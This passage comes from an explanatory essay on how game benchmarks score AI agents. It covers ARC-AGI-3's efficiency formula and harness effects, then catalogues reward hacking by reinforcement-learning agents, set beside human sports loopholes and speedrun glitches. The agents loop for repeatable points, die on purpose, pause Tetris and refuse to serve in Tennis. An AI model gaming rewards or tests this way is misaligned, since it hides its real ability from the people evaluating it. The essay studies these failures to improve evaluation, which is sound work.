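where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a human baseline. An unfinished level earns nothing. The printed formula in the technical report squares the cap as well, which would allow 132 percent, but the report's text gives a maximum of 115 percent. So does the official scoring program, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual system for playing these games.

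Each level's weight is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The table shows some possible results for a five-level game.

| Result | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Completes all five levels with as many actions as the human baseline | 100% |
| Completes the first four at that pace, then gets stuck | 67% |
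| Completes the first three at that pace, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Completes all five with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Completes all five with four times as many actions | 6% |

An agent that solves the whole game with twice as many actions as a person therefore ranks below one that never gets past the third level. The report defends squaring as a way to separate near-human play from wasteful play, because the first agent would otherwise still score 50%. That preference is legitimate, but anyone who mainly wants to know whether an agent can solve unfamiliar problems would reverse the ranking.

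### What the benchmark treats as costly

*ARC-AGI-3* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Efficiency could mean using little data, time or computing power, or taking little risk. In what it calls an "opinionated decision", the report measures all of these by the number of actions. Counting actions penalises an agent that tries everything blindly and allows a direct comparison with people.

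*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring penalizes exploratory actions quadratically but does not penalize internal computation. An agent can reason for an hour before it presses a key without lowering its score, while a person who presses the key to see what happens uses up an action. In a game where mistakes do little harm, trying things out can be the more sensible strategy. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run in dollars next to the score, but the formula does not include it.

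The scoring rule's cap of 1.15 prevents one kind of exploit. Without it, if people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds a trick that takes two, the squared ratio would be 100, and that one level could make up for failures on all the others.

The human baseline needs as much scrutiny as the Atari one. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the researchers ranked the people who completed it by number of actions. The baseline was the count for the person at or just past the middle, such as the third of four or five, so people who got stuck do not lower it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48%, so 100% represents a fairly successful player.

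The testers also had no particular reason to save actions. They received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, which encouraged them to finish quickly. The instructions for the AI models mention only winning. Neither the testers nor the models had been told that they were being compared on the number of actions, which weakens the comparison, much as in CoastRunners.

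At launch, the foundation reported that people could solve 100 percent of the games while leading AI models scored below 1 percent. These figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two of the ten testers completed every level of each game, while the AI figure is an average of squared efficiency.

### How the surrounding software changes the result

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the screen, sends the model's actions to the game, and controls what information the model keeps from one move to the next.

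The foundation began with a very simple harness because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever prepared it for the test. It had evidence that specialised harnesses can mislead. With a harness that researchers had developed on a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent in a version of one game but stayed at 0 in another.

In July 2026, however, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the simple harness had understated what its models could do. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older material, the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games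 rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if they are available to all users and were not developed for this test. He acknowledged that providers might then use different settings, but found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

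That article's headline could also mislead readers. OpenAI's 38.3 percent came from the 25 public games, which the technical report describes as materially easier than the private ones and excludes from the official leaderboard. Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent was an official score, so the two numbers do not show which model was better.

ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The other, a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

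Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that with the adapter Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to none. That is well above its best result with the standard harness at maximum effort. But the headline overstates the harness's role, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent with the same two kinds of help, and on easier games. Most of the difference between those results probably comes from the model. Constantin is right that many reports, including one by the same outlet, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness.

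Several models were close to the maximum score by the end of November. The table combines the highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* in December.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking depends on the harness: Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard one, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall. Both columns are useful, because a developer choosing a model for a product will normally keep its memory on, while someone studying how well a model copes with limited memory can learn more from the standard harness.

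The scoring rule gives 100 percent both to an agent that matches the human baseline on every level and to one that needs half as many actions. *VISTA* therefore also reports the total number of actions. The foundation is preparing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027.

### Which test isolates which choice

A comparison isolates a choice only if everything else stays the same.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a large change in the result suggests |
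|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | The agent and every point it earned | The claim depended on how good the human was |
| Time limit | The agent, the game and its points | The score partly measured endurance |
| Sticky actions switched on | The game and its points | The agent relied on exact timing or a memorised sequence |
| One feature of the game | The agent and, ideally, the points | The agent relied on that feature |
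| Harness | The model, the games and the scoring | The model's memory, or another part of the software, was limiting it |

Published experiments often change several things together. The retrained Rainbow ran under three new settings, and removing the monkeys from Kangaroo changed both the danger and the points available. The launch version of ARC-AGI-3 differed from Atari in its games, instructions, scoring and type of agent, so readers could not tell which of these differences caused a model's low score.

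None of these tests isolates the designer's decision about how many points each event is worth. An Atari agent that has learned to collect easy points will keep collecting them under sticky actions, and comparing its total with a world record does not show how it earned those points. ARC-AGI-3 measures completed levels and the number of actions instead of points, but it uses different games. Training an agent by curiosity replaces the points with another reward.

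To isolate the effect of the point values, a researcher would have to train the same algorithm several times on the same game, changing only how many points each event earns. The researcher would then have to compare the agents on a separate measure of the intended goal, such as how often the kangaroo reaches her joey. Delfosse and colleagues designed their tools to allow changes to the rewards, such as fewer points for punching monkeys and more for the rescue. If agents trained under very different point values rescued the joey equally often, the designer's choice of points would have mattered little to that skill.

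## Exploits that obey the game's rules

Some exploits use only actions the game's designer intended. The boat in CoastRunners steered, hit targets and waited for them to reappear. The game worked as its programmers had planned, but the scoring rule was at fault. Other exploits depend on a fault in the game's code or in the reward detector, the code or model that decides whether a rewarded event has happened.

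Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking roughly into two kinds. In the first, agents follow the scoring rule but miss the goal behind it. In the second, they avoid the intended challenge through glitches, omissions or unplanned interactions, even though the reward may be reasonable. Researchers usually respond to a flawed rule by changing the reward, and to a flawed environment by fixing the software or adding a constraint.

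Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between flaws in the reward and weaknesses in the environment "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment define a task together. They point out that the CoastRunners boat would probably not have gone in circles on a track without a lagoon. They sometimes classify an exploit by how researchers fixed it. In one experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then fought for them. The researchers changed how the edge of that area worked, so Dharna and colleagues count the exploit as a weakness in the environment. They would have counted it as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

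Classifying a behaviour by what someone does about it later is awkward, because the same behaviour can then change category. A more stable test is whether the software did anything its programmers had not planned, which it did in the StarCraft II experiment but not in CoastRunners. Dharna and colleagues also treat fooling a reward detector as exploiting a flawed reward. By this test it is a software fault, because a detector that reports an event that never happened has malfunctioned.

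When the software works as planned, the flaw is in what the scoring rule rewards. A player may be able to earn the same points repeatedly, gain more from a setback than they lose, or do better by not playing.

### Points that a player can earn again

In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives through a series of towns and robs banks. Toromanoff and colleagues found that a bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, and that their agent had learned to collect the same bonus over and over until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

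The CoastRunners loop scored more than finishing the course, but the Bank Heist loop scored poorly. The Bank Heist agent had found an easy source of reward early in training and never explored enough to find a better one. Researchers call such a policy a local optimum, meaning that small changes make it worse although a very different policy would do better. Reward clipping may have helped keep the agent in this loop, much as it discouraged strikes in Bowling.

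A researcher can tell these situations apart by comparing the loop's score with a competent player's. If the loop scores higher, a better learning algorithm will only find it faster, so someone has to change the rule. If the loop scores lower, an agent that explores more may abandon it without any change to the rule.

Researchers sometimes write the flawed rule themselves. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark from 2019, stages small battles in StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemies, measured as lost hit points or shield points. But units of one faction, the Protoss, have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again.

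Suppose a Protoss unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and every point of damage earns 1 point of reward. Killing the unit at once earns 150. Draining its shield ten times, letting it recharge in between, and then killing the unit earns 10 × 50 + 100 = 600. The designers rewarded damage without deducting anything when the shield recovered. Gran Turismo Sophy's passing bonus avoided this problem by also deducting reward for lost ground.

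In a 2021 NetHack competition at NeurIPS, an AI conference, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels of the dungeon and kept killing monsters instead of heading for the amulet. New monsters keep appearing, so a level never runs out of points. Going deeper also earns points, but it is more dangerous because the monsters there are generally stronger.

Dharna and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. The agents gave up little, since almost none could have retrieved the amulet anyway. The exploit did more damage to the score as a way of ranking agents. An agent that camped near the surface could place above one that explored further and died sooner, even if the explorer had learned more of what the game requires.

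### When a loop is worth more than finishing

A finishing bonus can draw an agent out of a loop, but it has to be large enough. How large depends on how far away the finish is and on the discount factor γ. A loop that earns r points at every step, forever, is worth

r / (1 − γ)

A bonus of B points that the agent can reach in T steps is worth about Bγᵀ. T​he agent therefore does better by finishing only if

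B > r / ((1 − γ)γᵀ)

Suppose the loop earns 1 point per step, and the finish is 300 steps away and worth 1,000 points.

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of the 1,000-point bonus | Bonus needed to beat the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 49 | about 2,040 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 222 | about 900 |
| 0.998 | 500 | 548 | about 912 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 741 | about 1,350 |

The loop earns a higher discounted return than finishing when the discount factor γ is 0.99 or 0.999, but finishing earns more at the two settings in between. At 0.99, the bonus for finishing is so far away that it keeps only 5 percent of its value. At 0.999, it keeps 74 percent, but the loop's endless small rewards add up to more. A researcher who finds an agent stuck in a loop therefore cannot assume that a higher discount factor will get it out.

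The bonus needed is smallest when γ = T / (T + 1), about 0.9967 in this example, and even then it must exceed 817 points. In general, if the bonus is less than 2.7 times what the loop would earn during the trip to the finish, looping gives a higher return than finishing at every discount factor. With clipped rewards, no bonus is large enough to beat this loop.

These figures assume that play has no time limit and that the agent earns nothing on the way to the finish or after it. Under these assumptions, the agent has no reason to loop for a while and then finish, because the value of doing so always lies between the values of looping forever and leaving at once.

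But if the race has a time limit, an agent that does not discount future rewards does best by circling until it has just enough time left to reach the finish. It would then complete every race, so a researcher who checked only whether it finished would miss the circling.

### Hunting saucers and milking bosses

Human players also look for points they can earn repeatedly. In Asteroids, a 1979 Atari arcade game, the player pilots a spaceship and shoots drifting rocks into smaller pieces, while flying saucers occasionally cross the screen. Phaser's page for a browser version, *Atari Asteroids* (2021), lists 20 to 100 points for a rock and 1,000 for the small saucer.

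The arcade game uses the same values. A large rock is worth 20 points, each of the two pieces it breaks into is worth 50, and each of the four smallest pieces is worth 100. Destroying the whole rock takes seven hits and earns 20 + 100 + 400 = 520 points. One hit on a small saucer earns almost twice as much.

In Asteroids, new rocks appear only after the player destroys the last one, but saucers keep coming. Skilled players therefore left one or two rocks drifting and shot the saucers as they appeared, a strategy they called lurking. According to the trivia site VGFacts, they could earn points for hours on a single quarter, and arcade operators complained to Atari about lost revenue. Atari issued a new program chip that made the saucers shoot better. Atari kept this change in the sequel, Asteroids Deluxe, and added enemies that chase the player.

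Whether lurking misused the game depends on whose goal one considers. Lurking took good aim and was a sensible response to the point values. But operators needed games to end so that the next customer could pay, and the score did not reflect how long a player occupied the machine.

An agent trained with clipped rewards would have no particular reason to hunt saucers, because each saucer would count as 1, while a large rock and all its pieces would count as 7. Rainbow-IQN, an improved version of Rainbow developed by Toromanoff and colleagues, was trained with clipped rewards and still learned to keep a game of Asteroids going indefinitely in all five of its training runs. The original Rainbow, also trained with clipped rewards, did not manage this in any of its five, so the 1,000-point saucers are unlikely to explain the difference.

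In shooting games, "milking" means delaying the end of a section to collect more points. A boss, the powerful enemy at the end of a level, may keep launching missiles or small ships that are worth points. The player leaves the boss alive and shoots what it launches, as the StarCraft II agents left Protoss units alive for their shields. Some designers prevent this with a timer, after which the boss leaves or becomes much more dangerous.

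People who hunt saucers or milk a boss usually know the point values of their options, so they can compare them, plan a strategy and teach it to others. In March 1982, for example, The Miami News published an article called "Beating the Video Games: Lurking on an Asteroid". The Bank Heist agent made no such comparison and repeated something that had earned reward before, though its loop was a poor way to score.

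### Setbacks that earn more than they cost

Designers usually intend losing a life to be a setback, but it can raise the player's score if it sends them back to an easy part of the game. In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird flees from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents learn to die on purpose at a precise moment. They then repeat part of level 1, where they earn more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

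Suppose an agent earns 10 points per step on level 1 but only 2 on level 2, and dying lets it replay 100 steps of level 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which Saunders and colleagues used, going straight to level 2 is worth 2 / 0.01 = 200 points. Dying first is worth 634 points for the replay plus 73 for level 2 afterwards, a total of 707.

This advantage depends on the agent being bad at level 2. If it earned 10 points per step on both levels, either choice would be worth 1,000 points and dying would only waste a life. But an agent that keeps returning to level 1 gets little practice at level 2, so it may never improve enough to prefer level 2.

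Saunders and colleagues describe this as a local optimum in which a human gamer would never get stuck. They did not test that claim on people, but it is plausible, because most players want to see the next level and accept that they will score badly while they learn it.

The exploit also depends on how researchers set up training. Ending each training episode at the first lost life, which Toromanoff and colleagues oppose, would remove the exploit because the agent would receive no reward for the replay.

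*When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016) describes a human parallel, a 1994 football match in which Barbados scored an own goal to improve its chances of qualifying for the Caribbean Cup, a regional tournament. Only one team would advance from the group of Barbados, Grenada and Puerto Rico. Barbados had to beat Grenada by two goals in its last match. If it won by one, Grenada would advance on goal difference, which is goals scored minus goals conceded.

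The organisers had also ruled that every match must have a winner. A draw led to extra time, in which the first goal ended the match and counted as two. The organisers wanted to encourage teams to win close matches.

Barbados needed to win by two goals and led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. The Conversation's *When scoring an own goal is the only way to win* reports that with about three minutes left, the Barbados players deliberately put the ball into their own net. A 2–2 draw would send the match to extra time, where a single goal would count as a two-goal win.

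A rough calculation shows why this made sense. If each team scored at a steady average rate of 1.5 goals per 90 minutes, Barbados had about a 5 percent chance of scoring in the last three minutes and about a 32 percent chance of scoring first in 30 minutes of extra time.

Grenada's players quickly saw that a goal at either end would now help them, because they would advance whether they won or lost 3–2. They headed for their own goal, but the Barbados players had anticipated this and defended both ends. The score stayed at 2–2, and Barbados scored the deciding goal four minutes into extra time. FIFA, football's world governing body, did not penalise Barbados, since the team had been trying to get the best result it could under the rules. The organisers never used the rule again.

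Officials have responded very differently to other deliberate setbacks that Kendall and Lenten describe.

| Event | Deliberate setback | Possible benefit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados v Grenada, football, 1994 | Barbados scored an own goal | Extra time, with a goal worth two | No penalty |
| Thailand v Indonesia, football, 1998 | An Indonesian player scored an own goal to lose | An easier semi-final opponent | FIFA fined both teams $40,000 and banned the player from international football for life |
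| Women's doubles badminton, 2012 Olympics | Four pairs tried to lose | An easier draw in the knockout stage | Officials disqualified all four pairs |
| Men's team sprint cycling, 2012 Olympics | A British rider crashed after a bad start | A restart | The result stood |

The cyclist, Philip Hindes, said after the race that he had crashed on purpose. The British team later said he had been misunderstood because English was not his first language.

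FIFA tolerated an own goal by a team that was trying to win its match and punished one by a player who was trying to lose. In both cases, the own goal improved the team's prospects in the tournament. People can therefore face punishment for breaking an unwritten rule, but agents usually do not.

The Barbados players also worked out their exploit in a few minutes, in a situation they probably hadn't practised. An agent that learns by trial and error has to die in a useful way by chance before training can make that death more likely. The own goal brought Barbados closer to the place in the tournament it wanted, whereas dying on level 1 brings the Road Runner agent no closer to completing the game.

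### Stalling

An agent may do best to stop playing if continuing is likely to make things worse. The best-known example is a program that paused Tetris just before it would have lost. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the program. The paper was written for a humorous computer science conference, but the program and its results are real.

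Murphy's method starts with a short recording of a person playing a game on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. A program searches the console's 2,048 bytes of memory during the recording for numbers that tend to go up, such as the score or Mario's position. It treats further increases in these numbers as winning.

Some numbers matter only in combination, so the program compares them in order of importance, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. This is the lexicographic ordering in the paper's title. In Super Mario Bros., for example, level 1 of world 2 counts as further than level 4 of world 1. A second program tries many sequences of button presses, returning to a saved position after each attempt, and keeps those that increase the numbers most. It searches through possible futures without being trained by reward.

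In Tetris, the player arranges falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear, and loses when the pile reaches the top. The program stacked the pieces very badly and never completed a row. Murphy suspects that the game's small reward for placing a piece looked like progress, so the program placed pieces as soon as possible without fitting them together. When the next piece was about to end the game, the program paused the game and never resumed.

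Murphy had not told the program to avoid losing, although people often retell the story that way. Its behaviour in another game, Bubble Bobble, suggests why it paused in Tetris. When the situation in Bubble Bobble looked bad, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until its search found a good sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy notes that some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising during a pause, and that the program probably counted this as modest progress. In Tetris, it presumably stayed paused because there was no good sequence left to find.

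The program could pause the game only because Murphy's recording included the start button, which he had pressed to get through the menus. An agent's behavior can depend heavily on which actions a researcher makes available.

Agents that learn from reward can stall for a simpler reason. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that in Tennis and Pitfall, an Atari jungle adventure, random play brings much more negative reward than positive. An agent therefore learns early on to do nothing, which in Tennis means never serving. If a point won earns 1 and a point lost costs 1, an agent that wins a fraction p of its points earns on average

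p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

per point played. This is negative until the agent wins more than half its points, while never serving always earns 0. An agent that wins 30 percent of its points loses 0.4 per point by playing. It could become good enough to win, but it would have to keep serving at a loss in the meantime.

Refusing to serve can even look impressive on a human-normalised scale. Suppose random play scores −24 in Tennis and a human tester scores −9, which is 15 points better. An agent that never hits a ball scores 0, which is 24 points better than random play, so its normalised score is 24 / 15 = 160 percent of the human level.

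The Arcade Learning Environment included a time limit partly so that games like these would always end. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the limit does not solve the problem, because agents still learn to do nothing.

People stall when the current score suits them. At the 1982 football World Cup, West Germany and Austria played the last match in their group a day after Algeria, another team in the group, had finished its matches. Both teams knew that a West German win by one or two goals would send both through to the next round and eliminate Algeria. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and neither side made much effort to score in the remaining 80. World Cup organisers have since scheduled the last two matches in each group at the same time.

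Stalling does not always work against opponents who can respond. At the 1999 cricket World Cup, Australia needed only 111 runs to beat the West Indies but slowed down sharply near the end. A slow win did less damage to the West Indies' scoring rate, which could decide whether they or New Zealand advanced. Australia would benefit if the West Indies advanced, because teams carried forward their points from matches against other qualifiers, and Australia had beaten the West Indies but lost to New Zealand. But New Zealand played the next day, knew exactly what it needed, and narrowly qualified. Kendall and Lenten note that nobody has proved the Australian and West Indian captains cooperated.

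The closest human case to the Tennis agent is a 1979 cricket match between Somerset and Worcestershire. Somerset would reach the quarter-finals of a one-day competition unless it lost heavily, so its captain, Brian Rose, ended his team's innings after one over (six legal deliveries), having scored one run. Worcestershire won in ten balls, and the match lasted 18 minutes, including a ten-minute break.

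Before the match, Rose had confirmed with the Test and County Cricket Board, which ran the competition, that the plan was legal. Eight days after the match, the board's disciplinary committee still voted 17 to 1 to expel Somerset, and Somerset supported the motion. Rose's players already knew how to play cricket and could play normally in their next match. But an agent that never serves gets no practice at Tennis, so it still has to learn the game even if a researcher removes the penalty for losing points.

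## How speedrunners classify glitches and decide which to allow

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible. Speedrunners mostly ignore the points a game awards and judge each playthrough by its time, which adds a second scoring rule to the designer's own. They also write down their rules, document how each shortcut works, and argue in public about which shortcuts should count. Anyone who has to judge an agent's exploits can use that work.

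### Time as a scoring rule

Speedrunners compete to reach an agreed ending in the least time. A coin in a Super Mario game raises the player's score, but a runner will skip it if collecting it takes a detour. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, calls speedrunning a metagame, in which players add their own rules and objectives to an existing game. To save time, runners of role-playing games often play in Japanese or Chinese even if they can't read it, because the dialogue uses fewer characters and scrolls past sooner.

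Speedruns are ranked by how quickly the player reaches the ending. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a reward of −1 for every frame until the ending. Going in loops then loses reward instead of earning it, and the CoastRunners boat, which outscored human players by circling for points, would have no finishing time. But puzzles and obstacles also take time, so the rule rewards players for skipping whatever the designer wanted them to do, and the typical exploit is a shortcut.

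Discounting would weaken the protection against loops. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, an agent that never finishes loses 100 points in total, and one that finishes after 300 steps loses about 95, so the agent gains little by finishing.

A speedrunner can also make as many attempts as they like, and only the best one counts. A record therefore doesn't measure how reliably the player can repeat it. Hemmingsen cites a Super Mario Bros. runner, known as darbian, who estimated that he had completed the game in fewer than 2 percent of his 14,000 attempts.

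### Any%, 100% and glitchless

Most popular games have several leaderboards, called categories, each with its own rules. As Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks (2021), in *Automating Speedrun Routing*, explain, the people who run a game decide on its rules, often by polls, and runners submit video to prove that they followed them. Three kinds of category are especially common:

- **Any%** runs only have to reach the ending, however little of the game the runner completes on the way. Glitches are welcome.
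- **100%** runs have to achieve every objective, as the community defines it. If the game displays a completion percentage, runners normally use that. Glitches are still common.
- **Glitchless** runs may not use glitches, or at least not the ones that the community has banned.

The choice of category can affect a run's time more than the player's skill does. Super Mario 64 contains 120 stars, and its designers let players face the final boss after collecting 70. The record for finishing with no stars stood at 6 minutes 20 seconds in 2023, while the best runs that collect all 120 take about an hour and 40 minutes, or about 16 times as long.

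New glitches can lead to new categories. In Grand Theft Auto: Vice City, runners discovered how to make the game jump to the end credits, and the any% record dropped from about 53 minutes to 12. The community accepted the new times and opened another category for runners who preferred the old route. Hemmingsen compares this to swimming, where front crawl took over the freestyle events and breaststroke got events of its own.

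Groß and colleagues also distinguish two ways of producing a run. In a real-time attack, a person plays from start to finish at normal speed. In a tool-assisted speedrun, the creator chooses the button presses for each frame in advance, saving and going back as often as necessary, and then plays the sequence back. Some tricks must be performed within a single frame, about 0.03 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is hard for a person but trivial with tools. Tool-assisted runs show how fast a game could be finished with perfect play, and human runners sometimes spend months learning tricks that first appeared in them.

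An agent that can save the game, go back and try again belongs with the tool-assisted runs, as does Murphy's program that paused Tetris. Groß and colleagues make much the same point about the entries to a 2009 competition for programs playing a version of Super Mario Bros. The winning program searched possible future positions for the fastest route to the right-hand edge of the screen.

Even any% has limits. Hemmingsen lists four kinds of action that invalidate a run:

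- tampering with the hardware, for example by tilting the cartridge in its slot
- changing the game's code
- faking the result, usually by joining recordings of several attempts
- using cheat codes, which are secret commands that the programmers put in the game

### Agents against the clock

Researchers have started to time agents too. The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2025, included a speedrunning track in which agents played Pokémon, choosing each action or short series of actions from the picture on the screen. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to nine games of several genres in *SpeedrunBench*. They argue that timing agents remains informative after several can finish a game, because a faster run is almost always possible.

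Their results for Pokémon Blue show the advantage. Three models got as far as the first gym badge, an early milestone, when playing from the screen. The times in the last column assume 60 frames a second.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 |

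A test that recorded only whether an agent earned the badge would have rated all three models the same.

In another version of the test, the agent writes a complete list of button presses, sees how long the run took, and edits the list up to 200 times. In SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario, Fujinuma and colleagues gave models a slow but successful run of 9,498 frames to improve, and none cut it by more than 12 percent. When given no example, most of the same models found runs about four to five times as fast as their improved versions of the slow run.

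The number of tries also mattered. When models could test up to 200 candidates before each edit, they abandoned the slow route, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7 percent of the human record with a result of 1,847 frames. Its earlier result of 9,428 frames, seen alone, might have led a reader to conclude that the model could not find a fast route.

These comparisons mix categories, because the human records are real-time runs, while an agent that edits a list of button presses is producing a tool-assisted run. Coming within 7 percent of a human record this way is less impressive than doing so live. In a comparison between tool-assisted runs, GPT-5.6 Sol started from an 18,834-frame run of the whole of Super Mario Bros. and made it three frames faster. But the original run dated from 2003, and other people had already beaten it.

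### The faults behind 237 glitches

A glitch is behaviour that a game's programmers did not plan, usually caused by a software fault. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) examines 237 glitches listed on the fan-written Super Mario Wiki, from four games released between 1985 and 1996. It matches each glitch to a type of fault in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue that security specialists use, and sorts the types into broader groups.

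| Group | Glitches | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state: the program does things in the wrong order or keeps outdated information | 107 | 45% | Mario leaves a boat by magic and can then walk on the sea |
| Errors: the program copes badly with a situation nobody planned for | 46 | 19% | The game tries to push Mario out of a wall and pushes him through the one behind him |
| Input handling: the program trusts a number it should have checked | 42 | 18% | Mario has 128 lives, loses one, and the game ends |
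| Code quality: the logic leaves out a check or mixes up two objects | 21 | 9% | A flying bullet starts to behave like a lift |
| Environment: part of a level has badly placed boundaries | 20 | 8% | Mario jumps off a wall onto a castle roof that should be out of reach |
| Misuse of a function | 1 | under 1% | The game finds no suitable hole for a mole to come out of, and crashes |

The standard catalogue had no suitable entry for 58 of the glitches, about a quarter, so the researchers added seven types of their own:

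- badly defined boundaries (20 glitches)
- behaviour that is surprising but correct (14)
- too many objects for the available memory slots (9)
- leaving one state before the next is ready (5)
- two different objects that wrongly behave alike (5)
- a correction that creates a new error (3)
- failing to check a condition again (2)

One glitch classed as surprising but correct is a way to collect unlimited coins in Super Mario 64. The program probably does what its programmers planned, so the glitch is closer to a loophole in the rules than to a software fault. A fan's list of glitches can therefore include both loopholes and faults.

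The 45 percent figure depends heavily on Super Mario 64, which accounts for 115 of the 237 glitches. Without it, the share of time and state faults falls to 37 percent. Forward and colleagues suggest that later games had more of these faults because they were more complex. A reconstruction of the code for Super Mario 64 has over 600,000 lines, compared with about 8,000 for Super Mario Bros.

The way they divided the work may also have contributed, since one researcher first classified the glitches in Super Mario 64 and another classified those in the three older games. A third then merged the results, and all of them agreed on the categories. They reproduced nearly all the glitches in the older games but none in Super Mario 64, and they inferred the causes from what happened on screen, without reading the code. Their list is a good guide to what can go wrong in a game, but the percentages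 may not hold for other games.

### A race that takes no time

In Super Mario 64, Mario can race a turtle called Koopa the Quick to a flagpole. The race begins when Mario comes near the turtle. If Mario is in the air at that moment, the timer doesn't start until he lands.

A player can exploit this delay by firing Mario out of a cannon so that he passes close enough to the turtle to trigger the race. Mario then flies from one cannon to the next without touching the ground until he lands at the flagpole. The timer starts when he lands and the race ends immediately, so the game records a time of zero seconds.

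Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The program checks a condition, in this case that Mario is next to the turtle, and acts on the result later, when the condition may no longer be true. All 17 glitches of this type in the study are from Super Mario 64.

If a researcher rewarded an agent for a low race time on the game's own clock, zero would count as a perfect result. A zero on that clock would not improve a speedrunner's time, because runners usually use an external timer that keeps running while Mario is in the air. Measurements made outside the game's software are harder to exploit.

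### From the first level to the credits

Super Mario World, released in 1990, has a glitch that lets a player skip the entire game. The runner SethBling used it to finish in 45 seconds, and by 2020 the record was 41 seconds.

In the first level, the runner jumps and throws shells to place objects at exact pixel positions. These positions determine numbers in the console's memory, and the runner picks positions that make some of those numbers form a memory address. A fault in how the game loads movable objects then makes the console jump to that address and run the instructions there, which play the closing credits and end the game before the runner has completed a level.

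Any% rules allow this because the runner used only the controller. They would disqualify a runner who reached the credits by editing the game's code, even though the result on screen would be the same.

### Four ways to judge a shortcut

Speedrunners of The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time use a trick called deathwarping, in which they die on purpose because the hero, Link, comes back to life at a fixed place, which can save a long walk. The Road Runner agent also died on purpose, but it did so to replay level 1 for points. Speedrunners would have no use for that, since repeating a level takes time.

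Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* (2014) distinguishes implicit rules from explicit ones. Implicit rules are those that players assume because the game's world seems coherent, such as the rule that nobody can walk through a closed door. Explicit rules are what the software allows. In *Ocarina of Time*, a well-timed sideways hop lets Link pass through a door in the Temple of Time, which skips three dungeons. A runner who does this breaks an implicit rule but not an explicit one, because explicit rules cannot be broken.

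On this view, the Road Runner agent broke only the implicit rule that a player tries to stay alive. The distinction helps explain why exploits surprise people, but it puts almost every exploit in the same class, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide which ones to reject.

Scully-Blaker also divides speedruns into finesse runs, in which someone plays like an ideal player but extremely fast, and deconstructive runs, which use glitches to break up the game's planned sequence. Dying on purpose is hard to classify because it is not a glitch, but an ideal player would not do it either. Groß and colleagues treat the two kinds as the ends of a range, so cases like this can fall in between.

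Hemmingsen argues that a game's code is like the laws of physics, not a rulebook. When Dick Fosbury began clearing the high jump bar backwards, he broke no rule and used the laws of physics in a way nobody had expected. On this view, a speedrunner who slips through a wall does the same with the game's code, and the programmers' intentions do not matter.

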